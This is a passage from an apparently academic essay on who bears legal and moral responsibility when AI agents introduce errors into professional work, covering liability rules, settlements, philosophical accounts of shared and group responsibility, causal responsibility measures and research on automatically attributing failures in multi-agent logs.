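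Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose joint and several liability for careless deployers and users of generative AI, as the EU now has for companies liable for the same damage from a defective product. This would help victims when the blame shifts to a user who can't pay, but not when it shifts to the victims themselves, since their share of the fault is normally deducted from their compensation with or without joint and several liability. The participants read short descriptions and decided alone, so a real jury, which hears evidence and argues about it, might divide the fault differently.

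The researchers also tested whether people would adjust their percentages once they knew the financial consequences. They explained a rule with a cut-off to some participants and showed them the payout from each division of fault. Only 10 of 258 answers then crossed the cut-off, compared with 3 of 131 from participants who had learned about rules without one. One person lowered the victim's fault from 50 to 49 per cent, just enough for the victim to get compensation, while giving the same reasons as before. Answers shifted slightly in victims' favour overall, but most people did not seem to choose their percentages to reach a particular payout.

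Another compromise limits each party's liability to a multiple of its own share. With a limit of double, the firm would owe at most 40,000 euros and the checking company at most 60,000, so the client could recover everything. The two limits add up to the whole loss because the insolvent company had exactly half of the fault. If it had 80 per cent, the others would owe at most 40,000 euros between them. The New Zealand Law Commission calls this rule pragmatic but finds no firm legal principle behind it, which seems fair, since it is hard to say why the limit should be double and not triple.

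### When one company settles

Many disputes end in a settlement, often before a court has decided anyone's share. Suppose the checking company pays the client 15,000 euros to be released from the claim, and the court later sets its share at 30,000. The firm is now the only solvent company left.

One method subtracts the 15,000 euros that the checking company paid. The client can then claim 85,000 from the firm and still recover the full 100,000. The other method subtracts the checking company's share of the fault, which is 30,000 euros. The client can then claim only 70,000 from the firm and recovers 85,000 in total, because it settled a 30,000-euro claim for half that amount. In *Department of Transportation v. Thrasher*, a Michigan Supreme Court judgment, Boyle (1994) contrasts Michigan's statute, which subtracted the payment, with the Uniform Comparative Fault Act, a 1977 model law that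 subtracts the share.

It also matters whether the firm can still claim contribution from the checking company. Boyle quotes the drafters of the 1977 model law, who saw a problem either way. If the settling company still owes contribution, as under a model law of 1939, it has little reason to settle. If a good-faith settlement frees it, as under a model law of 1955, the others may have to cover the shortfall from a settlement they had no part in. Subtracting the checking company's share avoids both problems, because the firm no longer has to pay any of it. But the client may be reluctant to settle, since it has to guess what share a court will later assign.

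In England, on the wording of the 1978 Act, a company that has settled with the client can still have to contribute, and it can also claim contribution from others. If it settled in good faith, it doesn't have to prove that it was liable, only that it would have been if the facts alleged against it were true. It can therefore pay an injured client promptly without first gathering evidence of its own liability.

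### When the client is also at fault

Suppose the wrong figure plainly contradicted the client's own accounts, and the court finds the client 20 per cent at fault for not noticing. The companies divide the other 80 per cent in the same proportions as before, so the firm bears 16 per cent, the drafting company 40 and the checking company 24.

The older rule of *contributory negligence* would leave the client with nothing, because any fault by the victim defeated the claim. Soon after the institute adopted its Restatement in 1999, Vandall counted four states and the District of Columbia that still had this rule. Most places now reduce the damages instead, in this case to 80,000 euros, though many US states refuse any compensation to a victim who bears half or more of the fault. The client recovers the full 80,000 from the two solvent companies under joint and several liability, but only 40,000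 under several liability.

The 1977 model law takes a middle course, in which a client at fault also shares the unpaid amount. The client, the firm and the checking company divide the drafting company's unpaid 40,000 euros in the ratio 20 to 16 to 24. The client bears about 13,300 euros of it and recovers about 66,700 euros in total.

Some places go further and switch to several liability whenever the victim is at fault. The New Zealand Law Commission objects that this discounts the claim twice. The client already loses 20,000 euros for its own carelessness, and it would then lose another 40,000 because a company it may never have heard of went bankrupt. The Commission also points out that a client who fails to protect itself hasn't breached a duty to anyone, whereas the companies have. The model law is less open to this objection, because the client bears only a third of the shortfall.

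### When nobody can prove who caused the loss

The client above could prove that each company helped to cause the loss, but sometimes a claimant can show only that one of several parties must have caused it. In *Summers v. Tice*, decided by the Supreme Court of California in 1948, two hunters carelessly fired toward a companion, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell whose gun it came from. The court held both hunters liable unless one could prove that the pellet came from the other's gun, because otherwise both careless hunters would escape liability and the injured man would get nothing. Lawyers call this rule *alternative liability*.

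It could apply to AI-assisted work if, for example, the firm merged drafts from two suppliers' agents and kept no record of which agent wrote the wrong figure. The client would still have to show that both suppliers were careless, as both hunters were. If only one was careless, the case for making the other prove its innocence would be much weaker.

The idea is harder to apply when there are many possible causes. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the same court considered DES, a drug that many companies had sold to pregnant women and that caused cancer in some of their daughters years later. A daughter often couldn't find out whose pills her mother had taken. Under a rule called *market share liability*, the court allowed her to sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug. Each was liable for damages in proportion to its share of the market, unless it could prove that it had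 not made those pills.

According to Scheindlin, some states require the claimant to prove each company's market share. Others presume equal shares and let each company prove that its own was smaller. Companies that can't do so then pay more, so the claimant still recovers everything. A claimant's chance of full compensation can therefore depend on who has to find decades-old sales records.

Scheindlin's own case concerned a petrol additive that had got into New York City's wells. Petrol from many companies had mixed together before it leaked, and the city had to prove only that a company's product was in the mixture, not that it would have done harm by itself. Scheindlin held ExxonMobil, the one defendant that hadn't settled, liable only for its own share. The company had to prove its share, but needed to show only a reasonable basis for the figure. This seems a sensible compromise when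 there are many contributors, because it spared the city from reconstructing the petrol market and ExxonMobil from paying for companies that were missing or insolvent.

Market share would be a poor guide to who caused errors in AI-assisted work. The DES pills had essentially the same formula, so a company's share of sales was a fair estimate of the chance that it had made a particular pill. AI agents differ in how often they get figures wrong, and the same agent may do well at one task and badly at another, so a supplier with half the market might cause a tenth of the errors.

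### Who should bear an insolvent company's share?

If every company could pay, the choice between several and joint and several liability would matter much less. The client would recover 100,000 euros under either, and after contribution each company would bear its own share. The main disagreement is about who bears the loss when one of them can't pay.

The New Zealand Law Commission recommended keeping joint and several liability because the victim is the only one who did nothing wrong. It rejects the argument, often made by defendants, that a solvent company that has to pay for somebody else is also an innocent party. The company pays only if a court has found that it wrongfully helped to cause the whole loss. New Zealand's government accepted the recommendation.

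Opponents reply that a party can be a wrongdoer to a very small degree. Vandall discusses a 1987 Florida case in which a woman was hurt on a racing-car ride at Walt Disney World when her fiancé's car hit hers. The jury put 85 per cent of the fault on the fiancé, 14 per cent on the woman and 1 per cent on Disney. The couple had since married, and the law did not let her recover from her husband, so Disney had to pay 86 per cent of the damages.

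Vandall defends even this result, arguing that the accident would not have happened if Disney had designed the ride carefully. Disney could study the danger and reduce it, while a visitor could do little about it. But if that is right, 1 per cent was a strangely low figure for the jury to pick. The case may be better evidence that juries are bad at putting numbers on fault than that the liability rule is unfair. Vandall also considers the facts unusual, and thinks the American Law Institute overreacted to the case by giving so much room to alternatives to joint and several liability.

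Nobody seems to know how rare it is for a minor party to end up paying for everyone. The New Zealand Law Commission tried to find out but couldn't, because court judgments are public but records of who eventually paid usually aren't. It still found the objection strong enough to propose an exception. A court could reduce what a truly minor defendant owes if the result would otherwise be clearly unjust, provided the victim still had an effective remedy. This looks better than a fixed threshold, since a judge wouldn't have to decide whether a company was 19.5 or 20.5 per cent at fault. But it would be less predictable, so a company buying insurance might prefer the threshold.

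Because the checking company is insured, it is the obvious one for the client to pursue, even though it was less at fault than the drafting company. Something similar happened in New Zealand after thousands of houses turned out to leak. Many builders had gone out of business, so local councils, which can't go bankrupt, often paid the builders' share. The Commission doubted that it was efficient or fair to make ratepayers the insurers of last resort. Its supplementary contribution would spread the cost among the remaining solvent parties, but it wouldn't help a council that is the only one left.

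Several liability has practical drawbacks. Because the client collects only one share from each company, it has to find and sue every company that might be responsible. The defendants also have a reason to blame someone who isn't in court, which lawyers call the empty chair problem. In the consulting case, the firm and the checking company might argue that the AI model's developer was 30 per cent at fault. If the court agreed and the client hadn't sued the developer, the client could lose another 30,000 euros. Australia adopted several liability for many financial and property claims after a large insurer collapsed in 2001. One commentator quoted by the Commission found that lawsuits then became considerably more complex and expensive.

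The argument for holding the consulting firm jointly and severally liable is stronger than the general one about innocence, because the firm chose the drafting company and could have checked its finances or required it to carry insurance. The client may not have known the drafting company existed. The argument is weaker against the checking company, which may have had no say in whose drafts it checked. The 60,000 euros it bears under reallocation seems easier to defend than the 80,000 it could bear without reallocation.

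## Can each contributor be fully responsible for the same error?

Under joint and several liability, the client can make the checking company pay all 100,000 euros, although the court assigned it only 30 per cent of the fault. A legislature might accept this simply because somebody has to bear the insolvent company's share. But the rule would be much easier to defend if the checking company were morally responsible for the whole error. Philosophers have long argued about whether several people can each be fully responsible for one outcome, and the answer doesn't depend on what a court would order.

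### Many hands and responsibility gaps

Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described the *problem of many hands*, in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top, or by blaming everyone together. Thompson thought both responses distort the idea of responsibility, and preferred to ask whether each official helped cause the outcome and acted knowingly and freely.

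Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) recounts that she found many hands at several levels. A company may have no single person responsible for every decision about a program. Separate teams write its parts, often using outside code, and the finished program depends on other programs and on hardware that can also fail. Machine learning adds more hands, because developers often start from a model that another company trained. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless think engineers can learn to trace harm through such a chain.

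In the problem of many hands, many people may be at fault and it is hard to find out who, whereas in a responsibility gap there may be no one at fault. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that keep learning create such gaps, because the maker or operator "is in principle not capable of predicting the future machine behaviour" (quoted in *Operational Agency*).

Other philosophers doubt that the gap is real. Johannes Himmelreich argues that commanders can have enough control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm to be responsible for that harm. Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a special gap, because holding people responsible is a flexible practice that can adapt to new machines. The consulting example gives both views some support. The manager couldn't predict which figure the drafting agent would get wrong, but did control whether anyone read the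 reports before they went out, and the client can reasonably ask why no one did.

### An argument that each answers for the whole

If there is no gap, there may be several responsible parties. One can argue as follows that each of them is responsible for everything:

1. Each contributor put the work forward as fit for use.
2. Each could have checked it or withheld it.
3. One contributor's responsibility is not reduced because others are responsible too.
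4. So each contributor answers for the whole error.

The argument also assumes that each contributor helped cause the error. A company that only corrected the report's spelling might have vouched for the report and been able to withhold it, but the company did not help cause the wrong figure unless it should have noticed the error.

A person can be responsible for a whole error without deserving the greatest possible blame for it. If a tired employee skims the draft and a manager ignores repeated warnings about garbled numbers, both can be responsible for the entire wrong figure, although the manager deserves far more blame.

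### Did every contributor vouch for the report?

The consulting firm put the report forward as fit for the client by sending it under its own name. The checking company vouched for the wrong figure, which was part of what it had agreed to check. The developer of the language model inside the drafting agent is a harder case. Cooper and colleagues observe that companies release general-purpose models that others use for particular tasks, and they think a model's creator may deserve some blame if it was vague about the intended uses. But a developer that clearly warned customers to check every figure did not put this report forward as fit for a client.

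A supplier can also limit what it vouches for by publishing an error rate. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin cancer detection system with an expected accuracy of 94 per cent. If it performs as promised, its developers can describe each of the six wrong results in every hundred as expected. This seems a reasonable defence for the developers, provided they told the clinic, but it is a poor one for a clinic that knew the figure and sent patients home on a single result. Similarly, a drafting company that admits its agent gets one figure in 500 wrong has given the firm a good reason to check the figures.

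### Could each have checked it or withheld it?

Some contributors can't judge the work. The employee who connected the two agents may know nothing about finance, and so may have had no chance of spotting the wrong figure. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, accepts ignorance as an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive can be blamed for a mistake they didn't foresee if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. By this standard, the employee isn't to blame for missing the figure, but may be to blame for approving the report without telling anyone that they couldn't assess it.

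Others understand the problem but can't stop the release. Thompson points out that officials who say "I had no choice" usually had a choice between unpleasant options, like Aristotle's sea captain who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. One should therefore ask which options a person really had. An employee who can raise an alarm but can't hold a report is responsible for whether they raised it. The options also have to be reasonable. In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees give the example of a bank teller who isn't responsible for a robbery because they could stop it only by risking their life. The case of an employee who would lose their job by speaking up is less clear. One would probably still expect them to speak up if the floor of a building might collapse, but perhaps not if the only problem is wordy prose.

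A company might also argue that refusing to do its part would have made no difference. If the checking company had refused to pass the report, the firm might have found a less careful checker. Thompson rejects this excuse because every replacement could use it too, and then nobody would be responsible for anything that enough people were willing to do.

The excuse relies on too simple a test of causation, under which an action is a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it. Suppose five reviewers all vote to release a report that needs only three votes. No single reviewer could have prevented the release, so on the simple test none of them caused it. Braham and van Hees use a weaker test, which lawyers call NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Any three votes were sufficient, and each vote was necessary to the sets of three that contained it. All five reviewers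 therefore helped to cause the release.

### When relying on others is reasonable

A contributor may be able to check the work and still have a good reason not to. Nobody can check everything they receive, and dividing up work would be pointless if everyone had to.

Under the "Downstream Principle" in Burgess's *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026), whoever accepts an input is responsible for accepting it. An agent doesn't have to act on a language model's reply, however confident it sounds, and the agent's owner is ultimately responsible for the agent. The end user has final responsibility for choosing to use the service.

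This rule is useful for finding somebody who must explain an error, because every handover has a recipient, but it seems too strict as a rule about blame. Suppose the firm chose a checking company with a long record of accuracy, gave it all the sources and saw no sign of trouble. If the checker then misses a wrong figure, the firm still owes the client an explanation, but it is hard to say what the firm should have done differently. The rule would also make the client responsible for trusting a report it had paid experts to prepare.

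Reliance is less reasonable when it is mutual. The drafting company might skip some tests because a check will follow, while the checking company samples only a few figures because it assumes the drafting company has tested its agent. Each is then relying on work the other isn't doing, and neither has a good excuse, because either could have found this out by asking.

### Is there only so much responsibility to go round?

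Suppose that three companies all vouched for the report and none has an excuse. Each can be as responsible as a single company that had done everything alone, because how responsible someone is depends on what they did, what they knew and what they could control, and none of that changes because somebody else also behaved badly. Many people would still feel that each company must be less responsible, as if a fixed amount of responsibility were divided among them. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman called this a mistake in *Sharing Responsibility* (1985).

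Compensation is a fixed sum, so each euro that one company bears reduces the amount left for the others. This may be why it seems natural to divide blame into percentages too.

Zimmerman's view is easiest to accept when either of two errors alone would have caused the loss. Suppose the client is deciding whether to buy a shop. One supplier's agent overstates the shop's sales and another's understates its debts, and either error would have been enough to persuade the client to buy. It would be odd for the first supplier to say that it was only half responsible because the second supplier's agent had also made an error.

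The case is harder if both errors were small and the client would not have bought the shop without both. Some philosophers think each supplier then only partly caused the loss, and so is less responsible than one whose error was enough to cause it alone. Zimmerman disagrees, because no action has its effect without help from the circumstances. The overstated sales figure, for example, would not have led to the purchase if the client had had no money to spend. The first supplier's responsibility shouldn't depend on whether one of those circumstances was another supplier's mistake.

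The other supplier's guilt does not itself reduce the first one's responsibility, whoever is right. If a faulty cable had corrupted the debt figure and nobody was to blame, the first supplier would have contributed just as much to the loss. So the third step of the argument holds, though somebody who caused only part of a loss might still not have to answer for all of it.

The consulting report resembles the harder case, since the client lost money only because one agent got the figure wrong and another missed it. It still seems right to hold the checking company responsible for the whole error. Its job was to catch other people's mistakes, so it can't reasonably object that the loss also depended on someone else making one.

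The argument therefore works for only some contributors. The firm and the checking company are each responsible for the whole wrong figure, unless the firm can show that it reasonably relied on the checker. The drafting company is too, unless it clearly warned about its agent's errors. The employee who connected the agents is probably responsible for something narrower.

The argument supports the New Zealand Law Commission's view that a company which has to pay in full is not an innocent party. It doesn't show that each responsible company owes the client 100,000 euros, because moral responsibility doesn't settle how to divide a bill.

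### How a vote can release a report that most reviewers reject

So far, each contributor has made a decision that can be judged separately. A process can also combine people's decisions into a result that most of them oppose.

Suppose the firm replaces the checking agent with three human reviewers. Each fills in a form with two questions: are the data sound, and is the method sound? The firm's software sends the report to the client if each question gets a majority of yes answers.

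| | Are the data sound? | Is the method sound? | Would this reviewer release the report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer B | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Three reviewers vote separately on whether a report's data is sound and whether its method is sound. Both checks pass by two votes to one, so the report goes out. But two of the reviewers think it shouldn't, because a report needs both, and one of them rejects the data while the other rejects the method.

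When a decision depends on three or more questions, a group that votes on each question separately can reach a conclusion that every member rejects. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) describes three judges who must decide whether somebody broke a contract. This depends on whether the person did the act, whether the contract prohibited it and whether the contract was valid. If each judge answers no to a different question, every question gets a two-to-one yes, and the court can find the person liable although no judge thinks so. The same can happen with larger majorities. If ten reviewers each objected to a different one of ten checks, every check could pass nine to one while all ten reviewers would refuse the report.

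The firm could instead ask the reviewers to vote directly on whether to release the report. They would reject it two to one, but the firm couldn't tell the drafting company what to fix, because a majority had approved the data and a majority had approved the method. This conflict between a group's reasons and its conclusion is called the *discursive dilemma*. A firm that wants to give consistent reasons for its decisions has some grounds to prefer separate votes on the data and the method, even though they can override what most reviewers think of the report as a whole.

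It is not obvious who is responsible for the release. Reviewers B and C each answered both questions honestly and wanted to stop the report. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that when all members oppose a decision reached in this way, none of them is responsible for it. Braham and van Hees reply that the members could have voted strategically. Reviewer C could have stopped the report by also calling the method unsound, and Reviewer B could have stopped it by rejecting the data. Braham and van Hees hold a person responsible for an outcome if that person had a reasonable way to avoid contributing to it.

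That may be a fair standard for politicians on a committee, but it seems a bad one for reviewers. The firm asked whether the data were sound, and a reviewer who answers falsely to block the report makes the firm's records less reliable. The firm would do better to add a button that lets any reviewer hold the report and explain why. A reviewer who doubted the report but didn't press the button would then be open to blame. Until the firm adds one, it makes more sense to blame the person who designed the form than Reviewers B and C.

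Thompson recommends looking for responsibility in the design of an organisation's procedures. Since these procedures are often themselves the work of many people over many years, Thompson would also appoint particular people to oversee them and correct their faults. If a bad procedure later causes harm, it will be clear who should have changed it. The overseers need to know the organisation well but be independent of it, and people who meet both requirements are hard to find.

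### Without a final decision-maker, something has to give

Braham and van Hees also prove a general result about decisions that several people make together. They consider three properties:

- The process has no *dictator*, meaning a person who can bring about any of the possible outcomes regardless of what the others do.
- It never leaves a *void*, so for every feature of the outcome at least one person is responsible.
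- It never *fragments* responsibility, so everyone who is responsible for some feature of the outcome is responsible for exactly the same features.

When there are at least three possible outcomes, every process without a dictator allows some combination of choices that leaves either a responsibility void or fragmented responsibility.

Their example of fragmentation is a hiring committee with three candidates. Ben and Alice are theorists, and Ben and Charlie are men. The chair's vote breaks a tie in favor of Ben. The member who voted for Alice is partly responsible for the hiring of a theorist but not for the hiring of a man. The member who voted for Charlie is partly responsible for the hiring of a man but not for the hiring of a theorist. Only the chair is responsible for both.

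The argument that every contributor answers for the whole error has a limit. A firm with no final arbiter can't guarantee both that somebody is responsible for every aspect of an error and that everyone responsible is responsible for the same things. Braham and van Hees would rather accept fragmented responsibility than leave parts of an error with nobody responsible or give one person the final say, and that seems sensible for AI-assisted work. The drafting company might be responsible for getting the figure wrong, the checking company for letting it through, and the firm for sending a report that nobody had read. The client may find it harder to compare their faults, but it will still have somebody to ask.

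The theorem shows only that voids or fragmentation can happen; it doesn't show that they are common. It also counts every feature of an outcome, even trivial ones, and leaves out the possibility that a group is responsible as a group. It is also a weak argument for bringing back a final arbiter, because an editor who can publish a page, hold it or send it back is a dictator over those three outcomes but not over what the writer puts on the page.

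### Holding the group responsible

Some philosophers would fill a void by holding the organisation itself responsible. List, building on earlier work with Pettit, develops this view by treating the organisation as a *group agent*, an organised group that has aims and beliefs of its own and acts on them. The separate votes show how a group can have its own beliefs, since the firm's procedure commits it to the view that the report is fit to send although most of the reviewers disagree.

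Responsibility requires more than agency, since List is willing to count even a thermostat as a very simple agent. It registers the temperature and acts to reach a target. To be fit to be held responsible, an agent must also be able to judge whether its choices are right or wrong and be guided by those judgements, have access to the information those judgements require, and have control over what it does. List thinks a company with suitable procedures can meet all three conditions, while a crowd of pedestrians can't.

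The standard example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found that the company was sloppy about safety at every level, but nobody's legal blame matched the scale of the disaster. List contrasts this with an unforeseeable stampede in a town centre, where the pedestrians, police and council all behaved properly. Nobody is to blame for the stampede, just as nobody would be for an earthquake. The ferry company was different because it was organised, could have learned how dangerous its practices were and could have changed them.

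List avoids arguing that groups must be responsible because it would be bad if nobody were. It might be an unfortunate fact that some harms have no culprit. Szigeti goes further in *Are Individualist Accounts of Collective Responsibility Morally Deficient?* and denies that anything is missing once we have considered what each individual did.

Zimmerman's point about the pie also weakens part of List's case. List worries that the individuals' total responsibility may be less than the harm seems to warrant. But if responsibility is not a fixed amount, people's shares don't have to add up to a particular total. The argument for group responsibility is more convincing where it relies on what the company itself could have known and done. The ferry company is a good candidate because it could have run its ships more safely, whether or not its employees' faults seem too small for 200 deaths.

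The consulting firm would meet List's conditions if it had ways to learn about errors, consider whether its release rule was acceptable, and change the rule. A company that released reports automatically, with nobody able to reconsider that process, might not meet them. That shouldn't help it escape blame. List suggests that the law could bar powerful organisations from operating in high-stakes settings unless they showed that they were fit to be held responsible.

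### Does blaming the group let individuals off?

Blaming "the company" risks leaving nobody in it feeling blamed. Thompson's example is the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001. In its 2004 report, the commission described failures at several American agencies but said that it did not aim "to assign individual blame". One of its chairs later said that naming people would have destroyed the commission's credibility. Critics, including a former White House aide, objected that it had let the people who made the key decisions avoid judgement.

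*The Phantom Menace of the Responsibility Deficit* argues that companies should not bear moral responsibility even if they can, because blaming them achieves nothing useful that couldn't be achieved in other ways and conflicts with the values of a liberal society. Thompson makes the related practical point that fining an organisation or condemning its behaviour doesn't require a theory of group minds, and that the consequences fall on its members anyway.

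List's reply is that holding a group responsible doesn't excuse anyone in it. Individuals still answer for carrying out the group's decision, authorising it or designing the procedure that produced it, if they did so knowingly and voluntarily. In the consulting firm, that could include the employee who ran the process, the director who approved it and the manager who wrote the release rule. If responsibility isn't a fixed amount to be divided up, the firm can accept blame without reducing anyone else's responsibility.

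This answers the philosophical objection but not the practical one. Managers may well prefer an apology in the company's name to an inquiry into what each of them did, and a busy client may stop asking once it has the apology. Thompson avoids this problem by objecting only when the organisation alone is held responsible. The firm should answer to the client for the report, and people inside the firm should answer for the choices that made the error likely.

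### What happens to the AI system's part?

The drafting agent produced the wrong figure, which raises the question of who inherits its share of the blame. Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The bullet helps cause the death but has no intentions. An AI agent has far more influence over the result, since it selects sources and decides what to write, but Cooper and colleagues still think it lacks the intention that moral blame requires.

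On Zimmerman's view, the agent has no share of responsibility that could pass to someone else. The manager is responsible for choosing an unreliable agent and for letting its reports go out unread, and whether the agent can bear blame doesn't change how responsible the manager is. Similarly, an engineer who tested the agent carefully doesn't become guilty merely because someone has to be blamed. Percentages make this easy to overlook because they have to add up to 100, so any fault taken from the AI system has to go to someone else, as it did when the mock jurors had to reassign its fault.

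If no individual did anything wrong, the organisation may still be responsible for running a process whose dangers it could have discovered. Perhaps each team tested its own agent properly, but nobody tested the two agents together, and the checking agent accepted any figure with a citation. Although no single team was obliged to foresee this, the firm as a whole could have discovered it by sending a few deliberately wrong reports through the process.

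Sometimes nobody is to blame. *Operational Agency* imagines a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates several more agents, which copy large amounts of protected material. The request was lawful, and the user didn't know how the agent would carry it out. The article proposes examining how the agent pursued its goal, what it could predict and which safeguards it had, as evidence of people's earlier choices. If the agent had no limits on copying, one can ask who left them out. But if the developer and the user both took sensible precautions and the agent failed in a way nobody had reason to expect, the case resembles List's stampede.

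This leaves a smaller gap than the one Matthias described. It covers only failures of an unexpected *kind*, and nobody in late 2026 could claim to have had no reason to expect a wrong figure from an AI system. The gap should also shrink as people learn how these systems fail, because a kind of failure that excused the first company it happened to may not excuse the next.

Groups of AI agents might eventually make it harder to decide who is responsible for an error. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest that AI agents could form group agents, as people do in companies. In their example, one agent finds news and company filings for a financial report, another extracts the figures, another analyses the trends, and a coordinating agent combines the results. Such a group could have aims and beliefs that none of its members has. By List's conditions, the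 group still wouldn't be responsible for the report unless it could also judge whether sending the report was right and act on that judgement.

List sees no reason in principle why a sophisticated future robot couldn't meet these conditions. Burgess imagines people treating AI agents first as objects, then as something like children, and only later as responsible individuals. Even then, the companies that built and used an agent would keep whatever responsibility they had. Similarly, an adult who gives a careless teenager the car keys is responsible for doing so, no matter how much the teenager is to blame for the crash.

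## Tracing an error to its contributors

To collect 100,000 euros from the checking company, the client mainly has to show that the company's carelessness helped cause the loss. The checking company has more to prove if it wants to recover contribution from the firm and the drafting company, because it has to establish what each of them did. A court needs to know which agent introduced the wrong figure and what the checking agent received before it can sensibly set percentages. The firm needs the same information before it sends another report, because replacing the drafting agent won't help if that agent had the figure right and the firm's own software garbled it on the way to the checking agent.

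### Wholly responsible, with a one-third share

Even when everyone agrees on what happened, it may be unclear how much each contributor mattered. Suppose three reviewers read a report before it went out and none of them objected, though an objection from any one of them would have stopped it.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure how close each contributor came to being decisive. A contributor is decisive if changing that person's action alone would have changed the outcome. If k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make a contributor decisive, that contributor's *degree of responsibility* is 1/(k + 1). Here a single objection would have stopped the report, so k is 0 and each of the three reviewers has a degree of 1. The degrees add up to 3 because the measure doesn't divide a fixed amount of responsibility among the reviewers.

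The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing out what a group gains by cooperating, divides a fixed total. To apply it, imagine that all three reviewers begin by objecting and then drop their objections one at a time. The report goes out only when the last objection is dropped, so the last reviewer to change their mind gets all the responsibility for that ordering. A reviewer's Shapley value is their average share over all six possible orderings. Each reviewer comes last in two of them, so each one's value is one third.

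If the reviewers worked for three different companies, joint and several liability would treat them similarly. Each company would owe the client the whole 100,000 euros, and after contribution each might bear a third of it. Somebody can be responsible for all of a loss and also for a third of it, because one measure is whether they were decisive and the other is the size of their share.

The parallel no longer holds if the firm starts requiring two objections to stop a report. If all three reviewers again stay silent, none could have stopped the report alone. Each would have been decisive if one other reviewer had objected, so k is 1 and the degree of responsibility falls to 1/2. The Shapley value is still one third. A court could still make any of the three companies pay the whole loss, because each helped to cause the release.

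The measures can also distinguish between people with different powers. In the last row of this table, a lead reviewer can stop the report alone, while two junior reviewers can stop it only by objecting together.

| What stops the report | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Any one objection | 1 each | 1/3 each |
| Any two objections | 1/2 each | 1/3 each |
| The lead's objection, or both juniors' | Lead 1, juniors 1/2 each | Lead 2/3, juniors 1/6 each |

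### What the measures leave out

Neither measure distinguishes a tired reviewer from a bribed one. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that their definition leaves out intentions and the alternatives a person had, both of which matter morally.

They account for what a person knew with a separate measure, the *degree of blame*, which is roughly the degree of responsibility the person should have expected to have. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, and only one rifle has live bullets, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

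In the case of the report, a reviewer who reasonably believed that one draft in 500 had a wrong figure would have a degree of blame of at most 1/500 for staying silent. That seems far too lenient towards a reviewer who never opened the draft. Chockler and Halpern allow for this by suggesting that one may need to consider what a person *should* have known, but somebody must then decide how carefully a reviewer ought to read, which the formula does not specify.

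The degree of responsibility also falls as more people contribute to the same outcome. If a candidate wins a vote by 11 to 0, each voter's degree is 1/6, and at 1,001 to 0 it is 1/501. A firm that released reports by majority vote could therefore lower every reviewer's degree by adding reviewers who approve everything. This conflicts with Zimmerman's view that other people's misconduct doesn't reduce one's own responsibility. It seems better to read the degree as a measure of how much difference a person could have made, not of how much blame they deserve.

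*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares its underlying definition of a cause with the NESS (necessary element of a sufficient set) test. Degree of responsibility can be a useful addition to that test. When five reviewers approve a report that needs only three votes, each is a cause under NESS, but two other votes would have to change before any one reviewer's vote became decisive, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/3.

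The Shapley value depends on who counts as a separate contributor. If two of the three reviewers in the original example work for the same company, that company's share is two thirds when each reviewer counts separately and one half when each company does. Calculating the value also requires knowing what would have happened under every combination of objections, and there are eight combinations for three reviewers and 1,024 for ten. A court setting a "just and equitable" contribution can also consider carelessness and contracts, so it would have little reason to adopt the Shapley value as its rule.

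Both measures also assume that somebody knows what happened. Chockler and Halpern discuss a case in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock gets there first. Only Suzy's throw broke the bottle, but a description that leaves out which rock hit it makes both throws causes. The same problem would arise if two suppliers' agents provided the same wrong figure and the firm's software used whichever arrived first. Without a record of the arrival times, nobody could tell which supplier's agent caused the error.

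### Which agent made the mistake?

Teams of AI agents produce long logs, and researchers have tried to automate finding the error in them. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first widely used test, Who&When. It contains 184 failures from 127 teams of agents that tried to answer research questions. An algorithm assembled all but one of the teams, and people designed the other. For each failure, three experts labelled the agent responsible and the *decisive step*, the earliest one at which a correct action would have turned the failure into a success. The labelling took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per failure, and the experts were unsure of between 15 and 30 per cent of their labels.

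The researchers then asked language models to read the logs and name the agent and the step. The highest accuracy was 53.5 per cent for the agent and 14.2 per cent for the step. On the team that people had designed, no method found the right step more than 9 per cent of the time.

Results were much better by late 2026. In *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had an AI system spend ten rounds improving a small language model and the software around it. The small model's accuracy at naming the agent rose from 38 to 68 per cent on the human-designed team in Who&When.

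Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, concentrated on finding the step where the decisive error occurred. They ran each log through a language model, recorded the model's internal activity at every step, and trained a smaller network to recognise the activity that accompanies a decisive error. They trained it on data from 1,496 failed runs and 1,044 successful ones. Their method found the right step in 33 per cent of the human-designed team's failures. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna found it in 18 per cent when it read the whole log at once.

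The table gives the best results from these two papers and from *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026). No single system achieved all of them.

| Collection of failures | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, teams assembled by an algorithm | 68% | 52% |
| Who&When, team designed by people | 68% | 33% |
| TraceElephant | 71% | 38% |
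| Who&When Pro | 69% | 91% |

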